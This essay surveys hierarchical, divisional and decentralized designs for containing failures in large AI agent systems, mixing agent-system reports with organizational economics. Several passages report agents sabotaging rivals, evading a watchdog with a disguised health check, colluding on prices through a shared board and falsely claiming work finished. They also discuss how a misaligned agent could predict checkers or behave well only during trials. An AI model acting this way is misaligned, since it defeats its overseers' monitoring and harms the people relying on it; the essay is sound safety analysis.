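# Hierarchical and decentralized architectures for containing failures in large AI agent systems

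## What large agent systems are and how one part can damage the whole

An AI agent is a language model with a role, some tools and enough freedom to act over many steps without a person approving each one. The tools might be a web browser, a code editor or a company's database, and ordinary software carries out the actions that the model's text calls for. An agent system is a group of agents working on connected tasks, and the links, tools and rules that join them. Some of these systems now have a thousand agents. Their organization matters because agents build on one another's work, so a fault in one can end up in the output of many.

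Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a small system of five agents that reviews code. When a programmer submits a change to a program, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the review into four parts and assigns each to a different agent, called a worker. One worker looks for security holes, another checks whether the tests cover the new code, a third checks style, and the fourth checks whether the change fits the design of the whole program. The orchestrator then combines their reports into one review. The system is a hierarchy because work and authority pass down from the orchestrator to the workers and results pass back up.

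If the security worker overlooks a hole, the hole goes through, because the other workers have other jobs and the orchestrator receives a report that nothing is wrong. If the orchestrator misdescribes the change when it assigns the work, all four workers may check the wrong thing, and then their clean reports are no evidence that the change is safe. A component's blast radius is the share of the system's agents, resources or output that it can damage when it fails. Even among five agents, the blast radius depends heavily on where the component sits.

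### How large the systems are

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The agents had searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They filed 19 reports for people to read.

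*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) puts the number of agents in the DNA search at around 950, as accounts of it usually do. But one agent can work through many sessions in turn, so the number of sessions can exceed the number of agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that used nearly 2,000 sessions to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The DNA search may likewise have had far fewer than 950 agents working at any one moment.

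*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with one as the lead and 999 as helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them.

Agent systems have become faster as well as larger. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, runs swarms of agents on large programming jobs. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* puts the peak rate of Cursor's newer system at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per second. The swarm Cursor ran earlier in the year peaked at about 1,000 per hour. A person could conceivably have sampled commits as they arrived at the older rate, but nobody can read them at the newer one.

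### Who may message whom

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, sort agent systems into four patterns by the messages that they allow:

- Independent: each agent sends its result to an aggregator and exchanges nothing with the other agents. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues the aggregator merely joined the results together, without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator exchanges messages with every worker, and the workers exchange none with one another. The code review above has this pattern.
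- Decentralized: any agent may message any other, and there is no orchestrator. Kim and colleagues had the agents debate in rounds until they reached a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who may also send one another a limited number of messages.

The independent and centralized patterns both connect agents to a hub, but the hub does more in the centralized pattern. Instead of an aggregator that only collects the agents' work, it has an orchestrator that also assigns the work, follows its progress and can send it back.

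With an orchestrator and *n* − 1 workers, there are *n* − 1 possible links, so four in the code review and 999 in the Fermat run. If any agent may message any other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so 10 among five agents and 499,500 among a thousand. More links give both warnings and mistakes more ways to spread. In practice, agents do not use every link, and in the small teams that Kim and colleagues tested, the decentralized pattern had no more coordination overhead than the centralized one. Its overhead was 263% of a single agent's work, compared with 285% for the centralized pattern, 58% for the independent and 515% for the hybrid.

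Large hierarchies usually have more than one level. In the Cursor system that Lin describes, planner agents repeatedly split a goal until each piece is small enough for a worker to carry out. Each branch of this tree is itself a small centralized system, so a failure in a planner near the root can damage much more of the whole than a failure in one near the leaves.

### Messages, authority and shared resources

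The four patterns leave out a good deal, as their authors acknowledge. Kim and colleagues represent an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the list of who may message whom, and Ω is the orchestration policy. This policy determines, among other things, whether an orchestrator can override a worker's decision. The labels "centralized" and "decentralized" mostly describe C. For questions of safety, it helps to draw two more maps. A map of authority shows which agents or people can assign work, overrule it or stop it, and a map of shared resources shows which databases, files, machines and models several agents depend on.

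The maps of authority, messages and resources in a single system can differ widely. In the Fermat run that Martin describes, authority was centralized. The lead assigned the work, and the helpers had instructions to check with the lead when a task was unclear. Messages were hardly centralized, because all 1,000 agents used one database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, so a helper's note could reach the other helpers without passing through the lead. Resources were partly centralized. Each agent had a separate machine with no internet access, but every request went through one gateway to one database and one code repository.

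Anthropic adopted separate machines after running about 100 agents on a single one, where it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The agents shared these resources, so runs could fail even if no agent did anything wrong.

A system with no central agent can still have a single point of failure if all its agents rely on one resource, which limits a common argument for decentralization. Anthropic's guide recommends a "shared state" pattern, in which agents coordinate only through a common store of findings, for teams that cannot tolerate a single point of failure. If one agent stops, the rest carry on, but every agent still reads from the store. Engineers can keep spare copies in case the store goes offline, but any false entry would be copied too.

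Shared files cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Lin reports that 1,173 agents touched a single file in one of Cursor's older runs.

Agents can also use shared resources to communicate in ways that no designer planned. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which agents acting as rival sellers kept their prices up together. Even after the researchers removed every direct channel between them, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. In a similar incident with far worse results in July 2026, which led to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a service they could all reach.

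The least visible shared resource is the model itself. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, and when they do, having many agents offers no protection. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents adopted the same tactic of flooding the system with automatic requests, about 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they share a model, a tool, a record or a service.

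### Components that err, are misled or are misaligned

An erring agent tries to do its job but gets it wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible hypothetical example. A forecasting agent in a manufacturing company misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then places rush orders for the materials to make 105,000 units, and the agents after it base their plans on the same figure.

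The purchasing agent in that story was misled into doing correct work on a false premise. The premise can come from an honest colleague, as it did here, or from a source set up to deceive. Anthropic tested the second possibility by giving an agent four scripted informants with overlapping views of a situation, one of which sent false reports at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable, but it could in principle detect the false reports by comparing the overlapping views. As the false reports became more frequent, the accuracy of the agent's route choices stayed near 85% with Claude Mythos 5 and fell to 62% with the weaker Sonnet models. Better models therefore help, but even the best of them still chose some wrong routes.

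A misaligned component pursues something that its developers or users did not want. In the clearest example from the same work, Anthropic's researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first told none of them about the others. The agents took the interference for hostility. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that found and shut down rival processes. One planned to have its program report the rival's language in a routine health check so that the rival's watchdog would leave it alone. The researchers' instructions built in the conflict but did not ask for sabotage or disguise. Nor did they make a fight inevitable, since nearly all the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

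That disguised health check shows why a check that works on errors may fail on misalignment. Suppose a checker catches nine in ten of a careless worker's faults. Adding a second such checker with unrelated blind spots reduces the share that gets through from one in ten to one in a hundred. This calculation assumes that faults are random with respect to the checkers. A misaligned agent that can predict what the first checker looks for can produce the kind of fault it misses every time. If the agent can also predict the second checker, adding that checker helps less than the calculation suggests.

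Cursor took precautions against this problem when its swarm built a database program from a manual. Lin writes that the company graded the result against a large set of tests and never told the agents that the tests existed. A high score would have been weaker evidence if the agents had known about the tests. Afterwards, staff checked the code and the record of the run by hand for cheating and shortcuts.

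Misled agents are hard to check for a different reason. Their reasoning may be sound throughout, so a checker that reads only the reasoning will miss the error, which can be found only by going back to the bar chart.

### Departments and divisions

Companies faced a version of this design problem long before AI agents existed, and two of their solutions recur in the debate. A functional structure, or U-form, splits an organization into departments by kind of work, such as purchasing, manufacturing or sales. No department can deliver a product alone, so only the centre can coordinate them. A divisional structure, or M-form, splits the organization into semi-autonomous units that can each do a whole job. A central office sets their budgets and checks their results, but leaves daily decisions to them. General Motors and DuPont adopted this structure in the 1920s.

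Suppose a firm uses agents to maintain ten software products. In a functional structure, one group of agents writes code for all ten and another group tests it, so a fault in the testing group weakens every product. In a divisional structure, each product has its own writers and testers, so the same fault weakens only one product, provided the divisions do not share the model or records that caused it.

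### What a good structure has to do

Three tests matter for any of these arrangements: how far damage spreads from a bad component, whether people can follow the system's decisions well enough to object in time, and whether there is a single point of control. A single point of control is one agent, person or service whose capture would give command of the entire system, or whose failure would stop it.

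The same feature can make a design do well on one test and badly on another. According to Anthropic's guide, an orchestrator's sequential decisions are easier to follow than a cascade of events among many agents. But the system halts if the orchestrator fails, and Reid and colleagues add that workers generally do not see the full task, so they are badly placed to notice when the orchestrator has misunderstood it. Isolating agents from one another limits the spread of damage but also blocks warnings. In the Fermat run, every request passes through a single gateway, which is as convenient a place to seize control of the system as it is to stop it.

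People who favour a central hierarchy think that one orchestrator, with checks on what passes through it, catches faults before they spread and gives humans one place to look. Supporters of semi-autonomous divisions argue that separating the system into self-contained units limits the spread of faults the centre misses, while a small central office keeps the units working towards the same goal. Advocates of decentralization answer that any centre is a bottleneck and a target for attack, and that agents dealing directly with one another can keep working when some of them fail or become harmful. Others doubt that structure matters much, because they expect a thousand copies of a badly aligned model to cause trouble in any structure and well-aligned, capable models to manage in most.

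## The case for a central hierarchy

Supporters of a central hierarchy want a second agent to approve each piece of work before anyone builds on it. In the manufacturing example, the purchasing agent ordered materials for 105,000 units because nothing checked the forecasting agent's mistaken forecast first. An orchestrator that compared the forecast with recent sales could have rejected it. Supporters also expect a chain of command to make failures easier to trace and stop, because each part of the job has an owner. People can start from the orchestrator's record to find out what the system is doing, and they can stop new work by halting the agent that assigns it.

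### Vetoes, owners and restricted tools

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Isotopes AI, a company whose agents analyse data. More than 50 agents work in teams as planners, executors and critics. The critics check plans, code and results against criteria set in advance, and the agent that wrote a piece of code cannot declare it finished. If a critic rejects the code, the team tries again and the user never sees the failed draft. The design is based on the financial audit, in which someone other than the company's own accountant certifies the accounts.

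Isotopes AI gives its critics vetoes rather than votes because a specialist may be the only agent able to see a fault. If one critic knows the accounting rules and four do not, a majority may well approve a report that breaks them. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues put the overhead of these checks at 38.6% across 522 production sessions.

The argument from responsibility is much older than AI agents. *In Praise of Top-Down Decision Making in Managerial Hierarchies* (Koplowitz, 2008) defends it against decades of consultants' advice to flatten organizations, and argues that under the right conditions managers should decide alone what their subordinates work on. In the theory behind this view, the manager also answers for what the subordinates produce. An AI agent has no job or reputation to lose, so it cannot answer for its work in quite that sense, but making one agent responsible for a decision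 still helps engineers diagnose failures. If one planner decided how a program stores passwords and the choice turns out to be unsafe, engineers know which instructions to read and which other decisions to recheck.

Dividing the work by role also makes it easier to limit what each worker can do. *Mozi* (2026) describes a system for drug discovery in which a supervisor plans and workers carry out the steps. In production, each worker has only the tools its role needs, so the research worker cannot start expensive simulations on a computing cluster. This limits the damage even if the supervisor fails to notice that the worker has gone wrong. Engineers could also restrict tools in a flat team, but they would first have to give its members different roles.

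### Approval by all or by any

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, expressed the case for checkpoints mathematically. In their model, reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an inventor turned down by one bank gets a loan from another.

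Suppose *n* reviewers judge independently, and each approves a given proposal with probability *p*. The hierarchy passes the proposal with probability *p*ⁿ. The polyarchy passes it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because it blocks the proposal only if all *n* reviewers reject it.

Suppose two reviewers each independently approve 90% of good actions and 10% of harmful ones. A hierarchy, which requires both to approve, passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the good actions and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the harmful ones. A polyarchy, which requires only one to approve, passes 99% of the good actions and 19% of the harmful ones. The hierarchy is much safer, but it blocks nearly a fifth of the good actions.

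Whether the hierarchy is the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common harmful actions are. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The hierarchy lets 1 harmful action through and blocks 1,881 good ones, while the polyarchy lets 19 through and blocks 99. The hierarchy therefore prevents 18 more harmful actions but blocks 1,782 more good ones, or 99 for each harmful action prevented. That is worthwhile only if a wrongly approved action does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. A bad edit to a draft would rarely do that much harm, since another agent can correct it later, but deleting a customer database or publishing a password easily could.

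The hierarchy also needs more reviewing when most proposals are good. If the reviewers act in turn, the hierarchy's second reviewer checks the 8,920 actions that the first approved, while the polyarchy's second reviewer checks only the 1,080 that the first rejected. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added evaluation costs to the analysis and worked out the best size for each kind of organization.

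A rejection is final in the simple model, but agents usually revise their work and resubmit it. If both reviewers judged each attempt from scratch, three attempts would get 99.3% of good actions and about 3% of harmful ones through the hierarchy, compared with 99% and 19% for the polyarchy. Retries therefore strengthen the case for hierarchy, provided someone limits them, because with a hundred attempts a harmful action would get through about 63% of the time. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns recommends a limit, after which the system asks a human or returns the best attempt with caveats.

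### Structures between the extremes

Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, extended the analysis to the full range of structures between hierarchy and polyarchy. They proved how to arrange a given number of fallible reviewers so that the whole is as reliable as possible, and they applied the method to a bank. The same 90% and 10% reviewers show why the middle of the range is attractive:

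| Approvals needed | Good actions passed | Harmful actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two | 99% | 19% |
| All of three | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Two pairs: both members of at least one pair | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| Two pairs: at least one member of each pair | 98.0% | 3.6% |

Requiring any two of three approvals leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than using a single reviewer, which neither pure form can achieve. Requiring all three stops almost every harmful action but blocks more than a quarter of the good ones. In the example with 10,000 proposals, going from two compulsory approvals to three would stop about one more harmful action and block about 800 more good ones.

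Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this kind of reasoning on language models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. They used half the items to choose how many approvals a committee should require, given how harmful wrong approvals were relative to wrong rejections, and measured the results on the other half. Choosing the threshold this way reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with majority voting, even when the calculation treated the models' errors as independent. The best threshold rose as wrong approvals became more harmful, as the theory predicts. The errors were not independent, so the 1% in the worked example is a best case.

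Sah and Stiglitz's result also concerns only approvals, which are one part of what an orchestrator provides. Two agents of equal rank that must both approve a payment form a hierarchy in their sense, although neither is in charge. An orchestrator can also assign work and merge the results without checking them. The model therefore supports compulsory approvals before high-stakes actions, but it does not show whether one agent should also plan and assign the work.

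### Why developers use orchestrators

Developers mostly give practical reasons for putting one agent in charge. Anthropic recommends starting with the orchestrator pattern for most uses, which it says handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the company's earlier use of the pattern in its own research tool. A lead agent plans the search, saves the plan and creates several workers, giving each an objective, an output format, advice on sources and limits on its task. The workers search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead then decides whether it needs more research, and at the end a separate agent matches claims to their sources.

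Anthropic's system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 workers, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. Anthropic's account persuaded Willison (2025), a programmer who had doubted that using several agents was worth the trouble. But the comparison was with a single agent, so it is not evidence that an orchestrator is better than other ways of organizing a team. Much of the benefit may have come from processing more text. On a related web-browsing test, the amount of text processed explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic's multi-agent systems processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

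Early versions of Anthropic's agent system show how much depends on the lead agent. Some versions created 50 workers for a simple question, and workers distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic dealt with these problems mainly by improving the agents' instructions.

Cursor's experience is closer to a comparison between flat and hierarchical teams, because the company tried a flat one first. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes agents of equal status that chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file while using it, so that two agents would not claim the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. A different method of sharing the file fixed some of this, but the agents still avoided hard problems in favor of small, safe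 changes, and none took responsibility for getting the whole job done.

Cursor then separated planners from workers and added a judge that decided whether to continue. Fortune (2026) compared the result to a software team. Hundreds of workers could now contribute to one program, and they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

*Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's fuller account the next month, describes several further redesigns. At one point Cursor dropped the judge and merged planning and supervision into a single lead agent. The lead had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review and merge code, and decide when the job was finished, but it stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and said it had finished when it had not. The final design was a tree of planners and workers like that of Cursor's newer system. The root planner writes no code, and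 each subplanner is fully responsible for its part of the goal. Workers know only their own task, and each returns a report that includes its concerns and any departures from the plan.

This is fairly good evidence for planners and clear ownership, though Cursor also changed its models and instructions along the way, and Lin thought the instructions mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. It is much weaker evidence for checkpoints. Cursor removed its integrator, an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, because it kept hundreds of workers waiting. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, since a single typo could halt the whole system. Instead, it accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested a clean-up before release.

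Sah and Stiglitz's model suggests why this was a reasonable choice for Cursor. The browser was a research project that nobody outside the company was meant to use, and another agent could soon repair a bad change, so wrong approvals did less harm than delays. A company whose agents send payments would have reason to choose differently.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a more controlled test, varied a single link of authority and kept the roles, instructions, tools, models and data fixed. Its results suggest that a manager's power to send work back may make the output worse.

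### When the checkpoint is bad or overloaded

Critics of central hierarchy object that the whole system depends on a checkpoint that can be as faulty as the work it checks. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found a version of this problem in human organizations, concluding that the quality of managers varies more over time when authority to appoint them is centralized. A very capable person at the top improves appointments throughout the organization, and a poor one presumably worsens them.

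A chain of compulsory approvals tolerates one careless reviewer fairly well. If one of the two reviewers in the worked example approves everything, the other still stops 90% of harmful actions, whereas in a polyarchy the careless reviewer would let all of them through. A reviewer that rejects everything is a bigger problem for the chain, because it stops all work. But an orchestrator usually does more than review. If it also writes the instructions and decides what the other reviewers see, its mistakes can get past them too, and a misaligned orchestrator could deliberately mislead them.

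Defenders reply that a checkpoint works better with a narrow job. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends an agent that only verifies, but warns that such agents tend to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It suggests telling the verifier exactly what to do, such as running every test and trying inputs that should fail. This approach suits code, which a verifier can test without knowing how it was written, but helps less when judging the work is as hard as doing it. Roles can also be too narrow. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a team with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more effort on coordination than on the work.

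Another reply is to put a stronger model at the top. Cursor tried this when its newer swarm built a database program. Lin reports that a run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Both eventually passed every test. Planning accounts for a small share of the text a swarm generates, so a developer can afford a very good planner. These runs show that a strong model can direct weaker ones, but they do not measure how many of the workers' faults it would catch. Anthropic has found, however, that its more capable orchestrators are increasingly able to judge work without a separate verifier.

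Defenders can also use more than one checker. Cursor gave some reviewers a worker's full record, others only its output, and others only the code. It also tried reviewers that ran on different models. None caught everything, but the combination did better, and Lin suspects that it improved the results a good deal. Differences between reviewers matter because, as *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns, supervisors built on the same model as the workers can inherit their biases. But each added veto also blocks more good actions. Ten independent reviewers like the one in the worked example, each with a veto, would pass only 35% of them.

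Extra checkers do not help if the last one is a person with too much to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. Sorting requests by risk reduces the load, since low-risk actions may not need a human. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them, which would reveal whether they have started to approve everything.

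Adding levels also spreads the work of supervision among agents. If each supervisor oversees ten others, a thousand workers need 100 supervisors, with ten more above them and one at the top. But the one at the top then sees summaries of summaries, and Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear over several handoffs. The top agent can still set goals and stop the work, but it has to trust the levels below for most of what the system produces.

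## The case for semi-autonomous divisions

Supporters of semi-autonomous divisions argue that the agent at the top of a large hierarchy should let self-contained divisions direct their own work, because most mistakes will then stay inside one division. Most of the evidence for and against this arrangement comes from companies.

### Du Pont and General Motors

The standard history of the divisional structure, or M-form, is Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* (1962). One of its main cases is Du Pont, a chemical company that had grown by making explosives. It had a functional structure, with one department for manufacturing and another for sales. After the First World War it was also selling paints and dyes, which were made in different factories and sold to different customers. If manufacturing and sales disagreed about paint, they had to take the dispute to the same few executives who settled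 all the others.

Freeland's *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation* (2001) summarizes the general pattern that Chandler found. Companies grew by adding products and taking over their suppliers and distributors, and profits rose at first. Then the number and variety of decisions overwhelmed top executives, and profits turned into losses. Du Pont's executives rejected a first proposal for divisions and tried a compromise before they accepted the new structure in the crisis of 1921. Their caution is understandable. As American Heritage's *Master Business Historians* points out, no management expert in 1920 would have recommended such a structure, because no organization had tried it.

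Each of Du Pont's main product lines now had its own manufacturing and sales. A bad decision about selling paint would mostly hurt the paint business, whereas a weak central sales department had hurt every product. The executives could also see how much each line earned and whom to ask about it.

General Motors had the opposite problem. William Durant had assembled it from car and parts companies that largely ran themselves, so it had divisions but little central management. According to Old Cars Weekly's *GM survived 1920 despite flamboyant leadership*, the company planned to make 36% more cars in 1920, and its experts warned managers to keep stocks of parts and materials below $150 million. Stocks reached $168 million in April, $185 million in June and $209 million in October, by which time sales were sluggish and the company was in trouble.

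The divisions did not need one another to build cars, but they depended on the same company's money and had all bet on rising sales. Their separate operations therefore gave them little protection against what would be called a common-cause failure in an agent system.

Alfred Sloan, who soon became the company's president, let the divisions design, build and sell their own cars but limited their spending. An extract from Sloan's memoir in The CFO's *How Sloan built cars and value at General Motors* (1999) lists central controls on investment, cash, inventory and production. The inventory rules allowed divisions to order from suppliers no more than three months ahead. *Inventory Control*, an engineering paper on the system, reports that this limit had worked satisfactorily for ten years.

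General Motors had to add central controls to reduce the spread of failure, which Du Pont had done by separating its products. A limit on orders capped the loss from one division's bad forecast, and head office's control of cash kept a division from spending money that the others needed. Uniform accounts let head office compare the divisions and see which was overstocked early enough to act.

### Who should make the plans

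The economist Oliver Williamson later turned this history into a theory, which Freeland sets out before criticizing it. Williamson starts from two facts: managers have limited time and information, and some will deceive the company to pursue their own goals. An executive who spends the day on one product's problems has no time to judge whether the company should make that product at all. And a division manager with a say in the company's budget has a reason to steer money towards their own division.

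The remedy for both problems is to separate strategic decisions from operating ones. Headquarters plans for the long term, allocates money and audits the divisions with its own staff. Division managers make the daily decisions because they are closest to the facts, but they stay out of planning and allocation. Without an effective headquarters, the company is only a holding company, as General Motors more or less was in 1920.

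Williamson's theory assumes that people may deceive, which makes it more relevant to misaligned agents than most accounts of organizational efficiency are. A division's lead agent might exaggerate how much computing power its task needs, or hide poor results. A central office with its own auditors can check both the division's needs and its results.

Freeland's own research fits this theory poorly. In company papers, many of which came out in an antitrust case, he found that Sloan had fought for most of his time in charge of General Motors to keep division managers on the committees that planned and allocated resources. Sloan's memoir, however, endorsed keeping them off. In 1945 all five car divisions had direct representatives on the committee that approved policy, authorized spending and reviewed the divisions' performance. The big outside shareholders, led by Du Pont, wanted the separation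 that the theory recommends, but did not get it until 1958. General Motors had just had the most profitable decade in its history, and its long decline came afterwards.

Freeland's explanation is that managers cooperate with plans they helped make and resist plans that others impose on them. The dates alone do not establish this, since General Motors also faced foreign competitors and then the 1973 oil embargo. Link (2013) likewise concludes that politics shaped industrial structure more, and managerial efficiency less, than Chandler thought. Still, General Motors mostly did not practise the separation during its best years, so it is hard to credit the separation for that success.

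This criticism weakens the case for excluding division managers from planning more than it weakens the case for limits on cash and stock. Agents may not resent being excluded, but a division's lead agent will often have information about its work that the central office lacks. A reasonable compromise is to let the lead agent submit evidence about the budget without giving it a vote. A deceptive lead could still submit misleading evidence, so the central office would need some way to check it.

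Evidence on company performance modestly supports the M-form. In *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, Armour and Teece (1978) studied oil companies between 1955 and 1973. They found that companies with the M-form were more profitable while the structure was spreading through the industry, but found no such relationship afterward. Competitors may have copied a real advantage, or early adopters may have been better managed to begin with. Profit is also a poor measure of containment, because a company can earn good profits for years while one of its units could ruin it.

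### Watches and walls

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) makes a more general argument for self-contained units. It begins with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds the parts one at a time, and if he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these groups into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

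Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. Tempus will get through 1,000 parts without one only about 4 times in 100,000 attempts, while Hora will finish a group of ten about 90% of the time. If *p* is the chance of an interruption and *T* = 1/(1 − *p*), the expected number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts is

*S* = *T*(*T*ᵏ − 1)/(*T* − 1).

For Tempus, *k* is 1,000 and the answer is 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each group and has 111 groups to assemble (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), or 1,174 steps in all. Hora is therefore about 1,973 times as fast. Simon put the figure at about 4,000, but Saltzer (1996) traces that to a mistake in the calculation and corrects it in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer engineering course at MIT.

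The story gives a good reason to split a long job into parts that agents can finish, test and save. It does not show that the agents should be organized into divisions, since a single agent could save its work every ten steps. The story is also about losing unfinished work, while the danger in an agent system is often that agents finish bad work and pass it on.

Simon discusses spread separately, in a section on what he calls nearly decomposable systems, where the parts within a subsystem affect one another strongly but the subsystems affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will reach about the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms will take days to disappear.

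Dividing agents into teams can delay the spread of a false belief, but the belief will keep reaching other teams unless somebody corrects it. Suppose a system has ten teams of ten agents, and in any hour an agent that holds the belief has a 10% chance of passing it to each teammate and a 0.1% chance of passing it to each agent in another team. In the first hour, one misled agent will on average mislead 0.9 of its nine teammates and 0.09 of the 90 outsiders. Once the whole team holds the belief, its ten members will together mislead about 0.9 outsiders an hour.

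A delay helps if an automatic check runs every few minutes, but it may be useless if the only safeguard is a person who reads a report the next morning. At its peak speed, Cursor's newer swarm would make 3.6 million changes to the code in an hour.

Simon's model also suggests how a small central office could monitor a large system. Once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building. A central office could likewise track a few figures for each division, such as its spending, its error rate and the number of tests its product fails. Sloan's uniform accounts did roughly this. The approach works only if the figures are accurate and trouble in one part of a division shows up in them.

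### Trying a change in one division

An organization can also cause damage by trying something new that turns out badly. In *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, Qian, Roland and Xu (2005) explain why divisions can keep such a failure local when functional departments generally cannot.

Suppose a company makes two models of truck. A new transmission might improve them, but it requires changes to the engine, and the engine must still fit the body. In an M-form company, each model has one manager responsible for both its engine and its body. One manager can try the new transmission while the other division carries on as before. If it fails, half the company's output is unaffected.

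In the functional structure, or U-form, one manager makes the engines for both trucks and another makes the bodies. If the engine department tries the change first, the new engines have to fit the old bodies of both trucks. If the trial succeeds and the bodies change too, everything has to be fitted together again. Qian and colleagues prove that in their model a trial in one department is always worse than changing everything at once. The U-form therefore has to risk the change across the whole company or leave things as they are.

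Let *p* be the chance that a new method works, *R* the company's normal output per period, *C* the cost of preparing both managers for the change, δ the value today of a unit of output next period, and *s* a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the divisions' methods are less compatible. An M-form should try the method in one division first if

*p* < (*C* + *Rs*)/(δ*C* + 2*Rs*).

If preparation uses up one period's output, δ is 0.9 and compatibility is perfect, a method is worth introducing everywhere at once when its chance of working is above 69%.

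The U-form saves on preparation, because one manager at the top fits the parts together for every product and the company pays for that work once instead of once per division. With the same numbers and perfect communication, the U-form does better whenever *p* is above 34%. But the top manager has to rely on messages from the two departments. If each department's message has a 10% chance of being wrong, both are right only 81% of the time, and the M-form does at least as well for every value of *p*.

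Qian and colleagues compare these predictions with the records of two planned economies. The Soviet Union organized production by industry, like a U-form, and its central planners handled about 12 million targets. China organized it mainly by region, and its central planners never handled more than 1,000. China began replacing collective farming with household farming in the late 1970s, starting with a couple of counties in two provinces, out of more than 2,000 counties nationwide. About 14% of rural households had switched by 1980 and more than 98% by 1984. A change in Soviet grain production involved at least seven ministries, and the Soviet Union launched its land reform nationwide in 1989.

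In steel, where the technology was well understood, the Soviet structure did better. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967, while China's rose from 13.3 million in 1969 to 61.6 million in 1989. These comparisons illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it, because the two countries differed in so many other ways.

A company could test an upgrade to its agents, such as a new AI model or new instructions, in one division first and compare the results with those of the other nine. The model of Qian and colleagues supports this for changes that might simply not work. But it assumes that all the managers want the same thing, so it doesn't cover a new AI model that behaves well during the trial because it expects a wider release afterwards.

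### What a division of agents would need

In the earlier example, a firm uses agents to maintain ten software products. Under the divisional plan, each product has a division of ten agents: a lead that assigns and checks the work, and nine workers that write code, test it and answer bug reports. A central office, here a single agent, oversees the ten divisions. People can oversee the central office or do its job themselves.

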